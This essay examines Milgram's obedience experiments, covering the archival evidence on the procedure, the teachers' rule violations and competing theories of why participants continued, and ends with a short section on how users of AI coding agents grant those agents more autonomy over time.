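This is plausible, but more switches also give a finer measure of where people stop. Milgram wanted to see people differ in this, which is why he added the learner's protests. The proposal shows that he had wondered whether gradual demands work better, though he never tested it. Jarrett (2010) is more definite in *Milgram’s personal archive reveals how he created the ‘strongest obedience situation’*, and counts the extra levels among the methods Milgram used to overcome people's reluctance.

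In these accounts, only the students' pilot used a scale with fewer switches. According to Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*, 60% of participants in the pilot went to the end, close to the 65% in the remote version with 30 switches. If both machines covered the same range, the steps in the pilot were about two and a half times as large.

The pilot doesn't isolate the effect of small steps, because too much else differed. The students' generator looked fake and their acting was weak, which probably made it easier to continue, but participants could also dimly see the learner through a screen, which probably made it harder. Still, the pilot gives no sign that Milgram needed as many as 30 switches to get most people to the end.

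Jarrett reports that Milgram also replaced the last label on the scale, "LETHAL", with the vaguer "XXX". A switch marked "LETHAL" would have been an obvious qualitative breakpoint, since no teacher could have told himself that the learner would only be in pain. It might not have stopped many people, because teachers in the remote version ignored every change of label before the learner's first protest, although none of those labels said that the shock would kill.

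Several other changes had little to do with the size of the steps. Some people in the student pilot said the learner could leave whenever he wanted, and Milgram noted that this belief may have emboldened them to stop. He proposed that the experimenter reply by taking responsibility. He dropped an early idea of making participants pledge to obey, and instead gave research on learning as the reason for the shocks. After noticing that some participants looked away from the learner while continuing to shock him, he tried putting a wall between participant and learner.

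Milgram originally planned to surround each participant with actors who would lead the way up the shock scale, as Solomon Asch had used groups of actors to study conformity. Participants alone with the experimenter were supposed to be the control. So many of them obeyed that he made the control the main experiment.

*Milgram's Obedience to Authority experiments*, Russell's longer history of the pilots (2011), concludes that Milgram kept adjusting the procedure until he was confident of a high completion rate. The 65% is therefore best understood as the result of a situation designed to produce obedience, though it is a real result, because the participants did press the switches. Small steps were one of many features that Milgram chose or kept while trying to raise the rate. He changed several of them at once, so we can't tell from his notes how much each one contributed.

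### What the experimenter said

Russell reports that Gibson and the psychologist Gina Perry compared Milgram's rules for the four prods with the archive and found that the experimenter repeated prods, used them out of order, reworded them, or left them out. Gibson also identified five more prods that Milgram never mentioned in print.

In one session, the experimenter left the room, supposedly to ask the learner whether he was willing to continue. A teacher who had hesitated because the learner wanted to leave would then have reason to think the learner had agreed to stay. If the teacher then pressed the next switch, it would be misleading to say that he had overridden the learner's demand to leave.

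Perry found that the experimenter strayed further from the script over the months. In the early versions, he stopped after the fourth prod. In the version with women, which Milgram ran near the end, he urged one participant to continue 26 times. That count shows how much pressure one person could face, though it isn't necessarily a breach of the script, because each new objection restarted the prods.

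This weakens the apparent finding that men and women were equally obedient, because the women may have faced a more persistent experimenter. The same problem affects any comparison between an early condition and a late one. If the experimenter became harder to refuse over time, participants in the later conditions will appear more obedient than they would have under the original script.

David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University, studied recordings of 140 sessions and tried to account for everything the experimenter did. In The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, he reports that the experimenter said "please continue" nearly three times as often as all the other prods combined, and that participants almost always continued after hearing it. Participants tended to leave immediately when the experimenter tried to argue. Kaposi found that the experimenter hardly ever tried to inspire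 or bully them.

The first prod had a better record than the later ones partly because the script kept the stronger prods for people who had already resisted it. The later prods and the arguments therefore went mainly to people who were determined to stop. The poor record of these prods and arguments doesn't show that they would have worked worse than "Please continue" on the same people.

Gibson studies the sessions as rhetoric, meaning attempts by each side to persuade the other. If the experimenter's arguments rarely worked, as Kaposi's finding suggests, persuasion is a poor explanation for why people obeyed. It may explain why some refused, since a participant who found a reply that the experimenter couldn't answer had an easier way out.

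Participants resisted a good deal. Matthew Hollander, a sociologist who analysed transcripts of 117 sessions, identified six forms of resistance, ranging from brief delays to explicit attempts to stop. All six appeared both among people who obeyed to the end and among those who eventually refused, though the two groups differed in how often and how they resisted. Milgram's label "obedient" therefore includes people who tried to stop before the experimenter persuaded them to continue.

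### Five tasks for every shock

For each shock, a teacher had to do five things: read out the question, mark the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and give the correct answer. In *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence* (*Political Psychology*, 2026), Kaposi and David Sumeghy examined whether people did all five. Petrova (2026) describes their results in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*.

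Kaposi and Sumeghy used recordings from the four conditions closest to the standard procedure. They excluded sessions with missing data or technical irregularities, which left 136 sessions, or about 17% of Milgram's participants. They counted two kinds of violation. In an omission, the teacher skipped one of the five tasks, for example by not announcing the voltage. In a commission, he performed a task in a way that defeated its purpose, for example by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't hear it.

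None of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure from start to finish. The table adds some details from *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* (Robbins).

| | Obeyed fully | Eventually refused |
|---|---|---|
| Shock sequences with at least one violation, on average | 48.4% | 30.6% |
| Protests during which the teacher read out the next question | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Participants with no violations at all | None | 7 |

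For those who later refused, the figures cover only the part of the session in which they were still giving shocks.

While the learner was fairly quiet, both groups made few violations of the procedure. Violations rose sharply once his protests grew stronger. After he fell silent near the end, more than 60% of the remaining teachers kept skipping parts of the task all the way to 450 volts, according to Robbins.

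The gap between 48.4% and 30.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone who obeyed fully went through the later phases, when violations were most common, but many who refused had left before then. In the heart-trouble version, for instance, half of those who refused had stopped by the time the learner first demanded to be let out. The two groups could therefore have had different average rates even if they behaved identically at every switch both groups reached.

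Leaving early may also help explain the seven people's perfect records, because it gave them fewer chances to make a mistake. If everyone had a 10% chance of making a mistake with each shock, about 35% would get through ten shocks without one, but only 4% would get through 30.

The figures for talking over the learner are better evidence, because Kaposi and Sumeghy also compared the groups at the same points on the scale. At every protest, fully obedient participants were more likely to talk over the learner than those who later refused. So the people who went to the end seem to have treated the learner differently while both groups were still obeying. This difference might have helped them continue, or it might only have been an early sign that they would.

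People who obeyed fully were also significantly more likely to skip announcing the voltage. Milgram had included the announcement partly to remind teachers that the shocks were getting stronger. Teachers who stopped saying "three hundred and fifteen volts" aloud may have found it easier to treat the next switch as just another switch. This might make a gradual scale easier to climb, independently of any desire to be consistent with earlier shocks.

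### Coercion, stress or haste?

Kaposi and Sumeghy emphasise the experimenter's failure to enforce his own procedure. During the practice round, he corrected teachers' mistakes and told them to follow the procedure exactly, but he rarely said anything when they later skipped steps or talked over the learner. Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that his silence let the memory study break down, so participants had to keep shocking someone even though the stated rules no longer applied. They think this may have worked as a form of coercive control, which would make it doubtful that participants obeyed willingly.

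The experimenter's behaviour showed which of the teacher's five tasks mattered to him. He said nothing if a teacher stopped reading out the correct answers, but he told the teacher to continue if he stopped giving shocks. It would be natural to conclude that the experimenter cared more about the shocks than about the learning.

But the recordings don't show whether participants drew that conclusion. Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge that anxiety, stress, forgetfulness or an attempt to cope with the situation could also have caused the violations. Someone listening to a man scream may lose track of a five-part task. He may also talk over the screams out of distress rather than indifference, because he can't bear to listen to them.

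Teachers may also have been hurrying. Burger noticed how busy the task kept his own participants, and the learner's longer protests would have delayed anyone trying to keep a steady pace. In the final phase, teachers also had less reason to read out the correct answer, because the learner had refused to answer any more questions.

Comparing teachers the experimenter corrected with those he ignored would help test the coercion theory. If his silence led people to continue, the teachers he corrected should have been more likely to stop, or at least to return to the proper procedure. The recordings may contain enough corrections to make this comparison, but he may have chosen to correct the people who seemed most confused, so the two groups might have differed from the start. A fair test would need a new experiment that assigned corrections at random.

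### Did people believe in the shocks?

The explanations so far for why people continued assume that they thought they were hurting someone. The psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland challenged this in 1968, arguing that participants could safely guess that no experimenter would expose the learner to serious danger. Some participants said much the same. One obedient man told his interviewer, "you're not going to cause yourselves trouble by actually giving serious physical damage".

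Milgram replied that 80.1% of participants later said they had fully believed the shocks were real or thought they probably were. But he never published an analysis by his assistant Taketo Murata, who had compared participants' answers with how far they went. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues returned to that analysis in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2020). According to spiked's *The Nazis were not ‘just following orders’* (2020), they had 656 questionnaires, which would cover about 84% of the participants.

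Murata divided participants into those who said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks and those who had not. In 18 of the 23 conditions, the full believers gave lower shocks on average. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Perry and colleagues conclude that believing in the learner's pain made people more likely to defy the experimenter.

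The main difficulty is that people answered the questionnaire afterwards. Men who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious reason to remember having doubts, and those who had refused could take credit for saving someone from real pain if they remembered believing the shocks were real. The division is also crude, because people who had thought the shocks were probably real were counted as not fully believing, along with people who had been sure they were fake. The count of 18 conditions also doesn't show how large the differences were.

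PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims* reports that in recordings, most obedient participants justified continuing by saying they believed the learner was not really being harmed. They may still have believed he was in pain, since someone who trusted the experimenter's assurance about tissue damage could think the shocks hurt without thinking they caused harm.

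In *True believers* (2024), the philosophers John Doris and Édouard Machery and the psychologist Laura Niemi reject disbelief in the shocks as a general explanation. They argue that it can't easily account for how people behaved in Milgram's experiments and the many replications, and that it fits poorly with what participants said about their experience. Milgram's variations seem to support them. When teachers could choose the shock level, most stayed near the bottom of the scale, and fewer obeyed fully when the learner was closer. Both results are hard to explain if most people thought the shocks were fake.

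Russell and his colleague Robert Gregory have a different reply, summarised in Russell's 2024 article. They argue that participants didn't need to be convinced the shocks were real, because a wall kept them from knowing for certain. Anyone who continued because they suspected the shocks were fake was risking another man's safety. In a version where participants brought a friend or relative to be the learner, one man told the experimenter that he didn't believe in the shocks. When the experimenter asked why he didn't just continue, then, the man replied, "I can't take that chance."

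This is a good answer to anyone who thinks doubt excuses the obedient participants, but it is a weaker defense of the 65% figure as a measure of people's willingness to hurt someone. Taking what seems like a small risk of harming a stranger is bad, but many people would take that risk and still refuse to do something they knew would harm him. If even a substantial minority of participants had serious doubts, the figure overstates how many would have gone to 450 volts without those doubts.

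Doubt about whether the shocks were real could also help explain why so few people refused late in the session. The experimenter stayed calm as the learner's screams grew worse, which may have persuaded some teachers that nothing serious was happening. Those teachers would have found the later switches easier to press, even if they felt no need to justify pressing the earlier ones. But nobody measured teachers' belief at each switch, and it is just as possible that the screams convinced some doubters that the shocks were real.

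### Was the pessimistic moral selective?

In *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, a social psychologist at the University of Helsinki, argues that the usual lesson of the experiments was constructed to look as bleak as possible. He accepts that they show that situations influence behaviour. But he argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure to raise obedience, timed the first sessions to coincide with the climax of Adolf Eichmann's trial for his part in the Holocaust, and edited his film to play down resistance. Participants' doubts about the shocks hardly feature in the familiar version of the story.

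Lönnqvist also cites research showing that interviewers pushed participants to explain their behavior as obedience, and passed over other explanations until they did. If interviewers pressed for remarks like "I was just doing what I was told," those remarks are weaker evidence of what participants were thinking.

The version with friends and relatives is the clearest omission from the published record. Only 3 of the 20 participants obeyed fully, and Milgram privately called it a powerful demonstration of disobedience. His 1974 book covers nearly all the other versions but leaves this one out. Russell suspects that Milgram feared more criticism of his ethics, since in one session the experimenter had pressed a father to shock his own son. That seems at least as likely as a wish to protect a pessimistic conclusion, but either motive would have kept the same evidence from readers.

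However, Milgram published plenty of evidence against the idea that people obey blindly. In *The Obedience Experiments*, Gibson counts 19 conditions in Milgram's 1974 book and finds that more participants refused than obeyed in 11 of them. Anyone who read past the famous result could see this, so much of the blame for the simplified story must belong to the people who retold it.

Lönnqvist claims more broadly that publishers, teachers and the media reward bleak findings about human nature. In three introductory textbooks, he found that negative topics such as prejudice and aggression took up about four times as many pages as positive ones such as helping. But he counted whole chapters and treated all work on conformity as negative. The page counts also can't show whether the textbooks gave negative topics more space than the evidence deserved.

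### What happened between the switches

The voltage rose by 15 volts every time, but the rest of the step could vary a great deal. One teacher might wait for the learner to stop shouting, read the question clearly and announce the next shock. Another might talk over the shouting and press the switch without naming the voltage. The experimenter might say nothing, repeat "Please continue", or depart from Milgram's script. Two people who gave the same 30 shocks could have had different reasons to stop along the way.

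Many participants did reconsider and said so, which makes it harder to argue that they kept giving stronger shocks because nothing prompted them to. The even increase in voltage may still have made each new demand harder to reject, but people often continued only after they had objected and the experimenter had dismissed the objection. Gilbert's idea that people need a breakpoint before they can stop doesn't account for how the experimenter responded when participants found one.

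One of Kaposi's transcripts, from The Open University's article, shows this happening at 405 volts. A woman announces the voltage and presses the switch. The learner, who had screamed earlier, makes no sound. The woman reads out the correct answer and the next question, then waits through a long silence. "Think he's alright?" she asks. The experimenter says, "Please continue." After another silence, and without saying that the learner's answer was wrong, she announces 420 volts and presses the switch.

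## Did participants obey orders or support the project?

The woman who pressed the 420-volt switch after asking whether the learner was all right may have felt that the decision was no longer hers. She may have believed in the experiment and wanted to see it through. Or she may have wanted to stop but been unable to tell the experimenter so to his face. Each explanation matches a theory of obedience, and the theories differ on what role the small increases in voltage played.

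### The agentic state

Milgram thought people either follow their own judgement or enter the agentic state, in which they stop feeling responsible and focus so much on what the authority wants that they lose sight of what they are doing to the victim.

The second half of this is hard to reconcile with the sessions, in which participants argued, sweated and asked after the learner. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, describe them as torn between two people making incompatible demands, which would be impossible if they had stopped noticing one of those people. Milgram answered that tense participants had only partially entered the agentic state. That may be true, but if both calm and distress are compatible with that state, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against his explanation.

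Milgram also collected some evidence on whether obedient participants handed over responsibility to the experimenter. After the sessions, participants divided responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner, in percentages adding up to 100. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who had refused held themselves mainly responsible, while those who had obeyed fully gave the experimenter only slightly more of the blame than they gave themselves. If they had handed over responsibility, one would expect a much more lopsided split.

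Grzyb and Dolinski still defend Milgram's theory of the agentic state, arguing that people answered after the session, when they had time to reflect and blame themselves, and may have felt differently in front of the generator. This is a fair point, though people who regret what they have just done also have a good reason to blame whoever told them to do it. What Burger's participants said during their sessions avoids the problem of hindsight and fits Milgram's theory better, since few of those who continued mentioned feeling responsible. But someone who intends to press the next switch has little reason to mention it.

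Critics also commonly object that obedience varied too much across Milgram's conditions, but his theory can explain some of that variation. Full obedience ranged from zero or close to it in some conditions to nearly 100% in others, which should not happen if people enter the agentic state whenever an authority appears. The theory requires an authority who is present and seems legitimate, however, so it can account for low obedience when the experimenter left or an ordinary volunteer gave the orders. It has more trouble explaining why obedience fell when the learner was moved closer, because the authority stayed the same. Milgram attributed that result to the strain of hurting someone nearby, but if strain explains the drop, it is not clear what the agentic state adds.

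### Working for the experiment

The social psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) think participants continued because they believed in what the experimenter was doing. Their account, engaged followership, comes from social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and follow whoever best represents the group. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney argue that participants identified with the experimenter's scientific leadership and goals, and not enough with the learner. On this account, participants knew they were causing harm and thought the cause was worth it.

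Milgram himself wondered in his unpublished notebooks whether "cooperation" might be a better word than "obedience". He also noted that people had come to the laboratory to contribute to an important scientific enterprise, not to form a relationship with the learner.

On this account, a participant chooses again at every switch. The learner and the experimenter each appeal to him, and he sides with whichever of them he identifies with more at that moment. He may press the 135-volt switch without much trouble but refuse to go on after 150 volts, because the learner is now demanding to be let out and is harder to see as just part of the apparatus.

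*Working Toward the Experimenter* (Reicher, Haslam and Smith, 2012) tested whether identification could explain how obedience varied across 15 of Milgram's conditions. Raters read descriptions of the conditions and estimated how far a participant in each would identify with the experimenter and the scientific community, and how far with the learner and the general community. Obedience had been higher in the conditions where raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more with the learner.

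The result is less impressive because nobody had measured identification in Milgram's participants. The raters inferred it from facts such as whether the experimenter was in the room and whether the learner was a friend, and every theory of these experiments predicts that those facts will affect obedience. A rater who senses that it would be hard to shock a friend may express this by saying that the participant identifies with the friend. There were also only fifteen conditions, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.7 between two measures would be compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9.

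Grzyb and Dolinski found that experts in social psychology expected participants in the heart-trouble version to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet 26 of the 40 participants in that version obeyed fully. This counts against the simple idea that a participant follows whichever man he identifies with more. It doesn't weaken the correlation, which depends only on how the conditions compare.

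### Does an order make people stop?

Participants in Burger's sessions were less likely to continue when the prod was more plainly an order, the opposite of what we would expect if they were following orders. Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority* (2014), cite an analysis by Burger and two colleagues in which 64% of participants continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and nobody after the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on." They also found no evidence in the Yale archive that the fourth prod had ever worked. One of Milgram's participants answered it with "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America". According to The Psychologist, Burger's team concluded that the experiments have less to do with obedience than with how readily people act out of character in certain situations.

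The fourth prod always came last, so everyone who heard it had already resisted three others, and it would be surprising if any wording had persuaded many of them to continue. If 100 people objected and each one who held out heard the next prod, then at Burger's rates 36 would hear the second prod, about 19 the third and 17 or 18 the fourth. The sample is also small. Only 23 people refused across Burger's two conditions, so at most 23 can have heard the fourth prod and refused. Even if all 23 did, a prod that worked 12% of the time would still fail with every one of them in about one in 20 such experiments.

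Grzyb and Dolinski add that the fourth prod broke a promise, because the experimenter had assured people that they could withdraw at any time. This explanation fits Burger's sessions better than Milgram's. Burger's participants heard at least three times that they could leave, while Milgram's heard only that the money was theirs whatever happened. But the prod was also false in both studies. The teacher was free to leave, so a man who replied "Sure I have a choice" was correcting a false statement as much as defying a command.

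The fourth prod was also probably not the only order. As Grzyb and Dolinski point out, a polite request from someone in charge can be an implicit command, and few employees would treat a stern manager's "please" as optional. The rule that the teacher move one switch higher after each mistake was clearly an instruction, and he had followed it many times before he could hear a fourth prod. One of the experimenter's stock replies, which Russell quotes, began "Whether the learner likes it or not, you must go on". The failure of the fourth prod therefore shows that a blunt order did not make participants continue once they were already resisting, but it is much weaker evidence about why they had pressed the earlier switches.

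### Thirty unpleasant descriptions

Alexander Haslam and colleagues ran an online experiment that gave each participant only one of the prods, to separate the prods' wording from their order. Participants saw 30 photographs of groups of people and had to describe each group with one of five negative words, such as "lazy" or "cruel". The groups became steadily more pleasant, from the Ku Klux Klan to a family walking in a park, so the task started easily and became increasingly distasteful. After each answer, participants read the prod and clicked either to continue or to stop.

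A separate group of 25 people classified the four prods beforehand. The table gives their most common classification of each prod, followed by the results for the 25 participants who saw that prod.

| Prod | Raters' most common description | Average picture reached | Finished all 30 pictures | Completed the final questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please continue | A request (88%) | 21.7 | 6 of 25 (24%) | 68% |
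| The experiment requires that you continue | A reference to science (44%) | 26.9 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 88% |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | An order (36%) | 23.0 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 64% |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | An order (76%) | 19.5 | 11 of 25 (44%) | 52% |

People who read that the experiment required them to continue went significantly further than those who read the polite request or the plain order. This is the best experimental evidence for engaged followership, because the prods were randomly assigned and nobody had resisted three others first.

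The experiment doesn't show that orders make people quit, though. More people finished the pictures after the order than after "Please continue", although with groups of 25 the difference could easily be chance. Across all 100 participants, the correlation between how order-like a prod was and whether people finished the pictures was practically zero (0.05). The order did worst on the other two measures, but the effect was modest. The order also appeared on a screen with a button marked "Click to Stop", so participants could see that it was false.

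It is also unclear whether the second prod worked because it appealed to science. Raters judged whether each prod referred to science and whether it justified continuing, and the two classifications were perfectly correlated. The second prod may instead have worked because it was the only one that gave people a reason to continue. A fifth prod with a reason unrelated to science would have helped separate these explanations.

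The questionnaire afterwards gave mixed support. The 68 people who completed it identified with psychological science (an average of 5.41 on a seven-point scale) and with the aims of the study (4.96), but not with the researchers (3.02). Alexander Haslam and colleagues reply that seeing the researcher as a representative of science matters, and liking him as a person does not. The scores did not differ significantly by prod, so there is no sign that the second prod worked by making people identify more. Perhaps it only reminded them of a commitment they already had.

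Grzyb and Dolinski dismiss the experiment as unrelated to Milgram's because participants harmed nobody, faced no moral dilemma and felt no real pressure from an authority. "No dilemma" seems too strong, since many people dislike calling a family lazy, even though the family never finds out. The experiment is evidence about what keeps people at a distasteful task, but we can only guess whether the same thing would keep them shocking a man who is begging to leave.

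A pilot for a later version of the task bears more directly on small steps. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports that 28 members of the public looked at four of the pictures and rated how willing they would be to do the task. On a seven-point scale, willingness averaged 5.36 for the Ku Klux Klan, 2.07 for American soldiers (picture 10), 1.89 for chefs (picture 20) and 1.61 for the family. Yet when 396 other people worked through the pictures one at a time, 269 of them (68%) described all 30. This looks like the gap between forecasts and behaviour that Milgram found, and the pictures the raters saw were ten apart. But the raters were only predicting what they would do, and no group in these experiments had to start with the family.

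### Does it have to be science?

If people continue because they believe in science, they should go further for research that seems more scientific. Birney and colleagues told some participants that the picture task was for neuroscience and others that it was for social science, which people tend to see as a softer science. Among 198 postgraduates, the neuroscience group described an average of 22.8 pictures, while the social science group described 18.1.

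That difference shrank when they repeated the experiment. In a second study the averages were 27.5 and 25.8, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Birney and colleagues had excluded 124 of the 520 participants because their comments did not clearly show that they had understood the task, and with everyone included, the effect disappeared. A third study, with 382 people, found no difference. Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then, and participants did rate the two fields as equally important. But it is at least as likely that the first study overestimated the effect.

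A more direct problem for the theory is that, in the third study, how worthwhile people thought the research was hardly predicted how far they went (a correlation of 0.08, not significant). Feeling obliged to the researchers (0.15) and taking part for the money (0.16) predicted it slightly better. In a fourth study, people who saw the research as more genuinely scientific tended to trust the researchers more, dislike the task less and describe more pictures. But they reported these attitudes after they had finished or quit, and people who have just labelled 30 groups of people for a study have a motive to think well of it.

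The evidence so far concerns photographs, but Grzyb and colleagues varied the stated purpose of a study that used a learner and apparent electric shocks. They recruited people online and replaced Milgram's large generator with a small device connected to a computer. Some sessions took place at a university and others elsewhere. The experimenter presented the study either as science or as marketing research, which participants believed was a purely commercial test of how people memorise words. Neither the place nor the purpose made a significant difference to obedience, which was close to what Milgram had found.

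This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people were serving science in particular, but the purpose may still have made some difference. With groups of the size this team usually tests, a moderate fall in obedience could easily be missed. Reicher and Haslam could also say that people can identify with a company's research, or with a competent professional whatever he is studying. That may be right, but it changes the theory, because if people can identify with any organised project, "belief in the project" may mean little more than having agreed to help with it.

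Milgram's change of setting is weak evidence for either side. Birney and colleagues cite the fall in obedience to 48% when he moved from Yale to an office building in Bridgeport. There, 19 of 40 people obeyed, compared with 26 of 40 in the heart-trouble version, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about 11% of the time. With a different pair of actors at Yale, 20 of 40 obeyed. The *Meta-Milgram* analysis also found no significant effect of the move.

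### What participants said afterwards

In a 2015 study, Alexander Haslam, Reicher and two colleagues examined comments in the Yale archive that participants had written in response to Milgram's debriefing. Many participants seemed pleased to have taken part. Haslam and Reicher quote one man they consider typical, who was "happy to have been of service" and told Milgram to "Continue your experiments by all means as long as good can come of them." They consider such comments among the most compelling evidence that people gave the shocks because they identified with Milgram's scientific goals.

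The cards are weak evidence that participants supported the project during the experiment, because they were written afterward. By then Milgram had praised the participants for making some personal sacrifice to advance science, and Haslam and Reicher themselves say that this praise protected people from doubts about what they had done. A man who was relieved to accept that explanation may not have been thinking about science when he reached 300 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski raise the same objection to later accounts in general, because saying that they contributed to science protects people's self-esteem. The cards do show how easily an institution can lead people to accept something that had distressed them.

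The interviews that Milgram's staff recorded immediately after the sessions are better evidence, because participants had only minutes to reflect. The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed these recordings. According to Birney and colleagues, 11 of 46 participants (24%) said without prompting that they had given the shocks because they were convinced of the experiment's importance. Birney and colleagues see this as support for engaged followership, but the other 35 did not say this. Obedient participants more often described the situation as uncomfortable but basically harmless.

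Haslam and Reicher replied that the interviewer's questions had put participants on the defensive, giving them little occasion to praise science, and that trust in the experimenter is itself a sign of shared identity. The first point is reasonable, but the second stretches the theory a long way. People trust pilots and dentists without sharing an identity with them in any meaningful sense, and if ordinary trust counts as followership, almost any willing participant would be a follower.

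Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, conclude that the recordings support several explanations, including engaged followership. This seems right, because the 26 people who pressed the last switch could have done so for different reasons, and one person's reasons could have differed between 60 volts and 400.

### Avoiding a scene

A participant could also think the experiment was wrong and want to stop, but continue because stopping meant a confrontation. Milgram wrote that participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off. In 2024, Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler made this dread central to their explanation. Grzyb and Dolinski, who describe this explanation, credit Künstler with comparing conditions by whether people could stop without a direct clash. Full obedience was 11% where they could and 55% where they could not.

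Some of what participants did fits this account much better than the followership account. For example, some teachers lied to the experimenter by telephone about raising the shocks. Someone who only wanted to avoid a row might do that, but someone who believed in the research would not feed it false data. Kaposi and Sumeghy found that fully obedient participants broke the rules of the memory test in almost half of their shock sequences. This also fits the followership account less well, though stress could explain it too.

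Künstler's averages also reflect other differences between the conditions. In the free-choice version, for example, teachers could keep the shocks low without a clash, but they also had no instruction to raise them. Either factor would predict low obedience, and comparing averages cannot separate their effects.

Fear of a face-to-face clash also doesn't fully explain why people continue when nobody else is in the room. In the first picture experiment, 47 of 100 people finished although they could have left with one click. In the Polish experiment that varied where the experimenter sat, 59 of 80 people pressed all ten switches when he was in another room. The pictures harmed nobody and the Polish shocks stopped at 150 volts, so perhaps people needed less pressure to continue, but they must have had some motive other than avoiding a clash.

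Grzyb and Dolinski's own view is broader and probably easier to defend. They think participants wanted to avoid both hurting the learner and disappointing the experimenter, and that obedience depended on which seemed worse at the time. This covers refusals by telephone as well as in person. It also explains why participants found it easier to stop when two experimenters disagreed, since one of them would approve of either choice. But the theory is so flexible that it predicts little until somebody measures how unpleasant each option is.

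### What would the small steps be doing?

If Milgram was right about the agentic state, small steps help to dull a person's judgement and should matter most at the beginning, when harmless shocks let the experimenter take charge before the teacher has any reason to question him. Once the teacher has stopped judging for himself, neither the size of the next step nor a new protest should make much difference. But in the heart-trouble version, refusals rose sharply when the learner first demanded to be let out, so at least some teachers were still judging for themselves after ten switches.

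Followership theorists Haslam and colleagues reject the idea that small steps carry people down a slippery slope. They compare a distasteful task to a mountain that people climb for a purpose. Their data fit this reasonably well. All 100 participants in the first picture experiment faced the same gradual sequence, but only 6 of the 25 given a polite request finished it, compared with 16 of the 25 who read that the experiment required it. Small steps could still deepen a person's commitment to the shared aim, because each one is a further contribution, and somebody who has put half an hour into a study has more reason to want it to succeed. Nobody has shown that this happened. Showing it would require measuring identification repeatedly during a session, and the picture experiments measured it only at the end.

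A person might also have committed before the first step. One lesson the University of Regensburg (2023) drew from an experiment in which people believed they were grinding up live beetles is that people seem to feel bound by an initial agreement, even when it turns out badly for them. If so, participants would take the later steps to keep their agreement, and the size of those steps would not matter much.

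The confrontation account gives small steps the most to do, because they let a person put off an awkward refusal. Let *c* be how bad it feels to refuse the experimenter, and let *h* be how bad it feels to do the additional harm of one more switch. A teacher who thinks only about the next switch presses it whenever

h < c

Suppose that refusing feels as bad to a participant as the harm of five switches. He would refuse to start at the sixth switch or above, but he would never refuse if asked to go up one switch at a time, because each time he compares the full unpleasantness of refusing with the harm of a single step. After thirty steps, he has accepted six times the most he would have accepted at once. He may even intend to stop at the next switch, but the comparison is the same when he gets there.

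This simple model fits several of Milgram's results. The learner's first demand makes one step feel much worse, so *h* rises above *c* for some people and they refuse at that point. When teachers could choose the shock level, staying low offended nobody, so *c* was close to zero and most stayed near the lowest levels. The model also explains why small steps might need an authority to work, since without one people have no refusal to put off.

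The confrontation account also has to explain Dolinski and Grzyb's 2016 experiment, in which people who faced the 150-volt switch straight away did not refuse clearly more often. It can do so only if most people would rather give a stranger a 150-volt shock than argue with a professor, which is not absurd given how many gave the shock. Small steps should then matter only at voltages where a single demand would feel worse than the argument, which for many people may be well above 150 volts. An easier test than raising the voltage would be to let participants end the session by pressing a button, without speaking to anyone. The account predicts that gradual escalation would then lose most of its advantage over a single large demand.

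## Do users grant AI agents more autonomy step by step?

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, such as by running a program, changing a file or sending a message. Users decide, within the limits the product sets, which of these actions need their approval. Most of the evidence on how those decisions change over time comes from coding agents, which programmers adopted early.

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could approve the single action, tell the agent not to ask again about that kind of command, write a rule allowing a whole class of commands, or turn off all prompts. They could also give the agent longer tasks, so that it did more before they looked at the result.

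These steps are much less even than Milgram's. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Some of these rules allowed any command at all. Many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Milgram's teachers could see the size of each step on the panel, but someone tired of approving scripts one at a time may think of a Python rule as a small convenience.

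Products also offer few levels of autonomy to choose from. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares five commercial agents with 21 proposals from the research literature, finds that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automatic reviewer that users can barely control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Anthropic made such a choice on August 14, 2026, when it began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which a classifier allows actions that look safe and blocks risky ones. Those users start with a partly autonomous agent without having granted it that autonomy step by step.

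### What changes with experience

The best usage data come from before that change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code behind them used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

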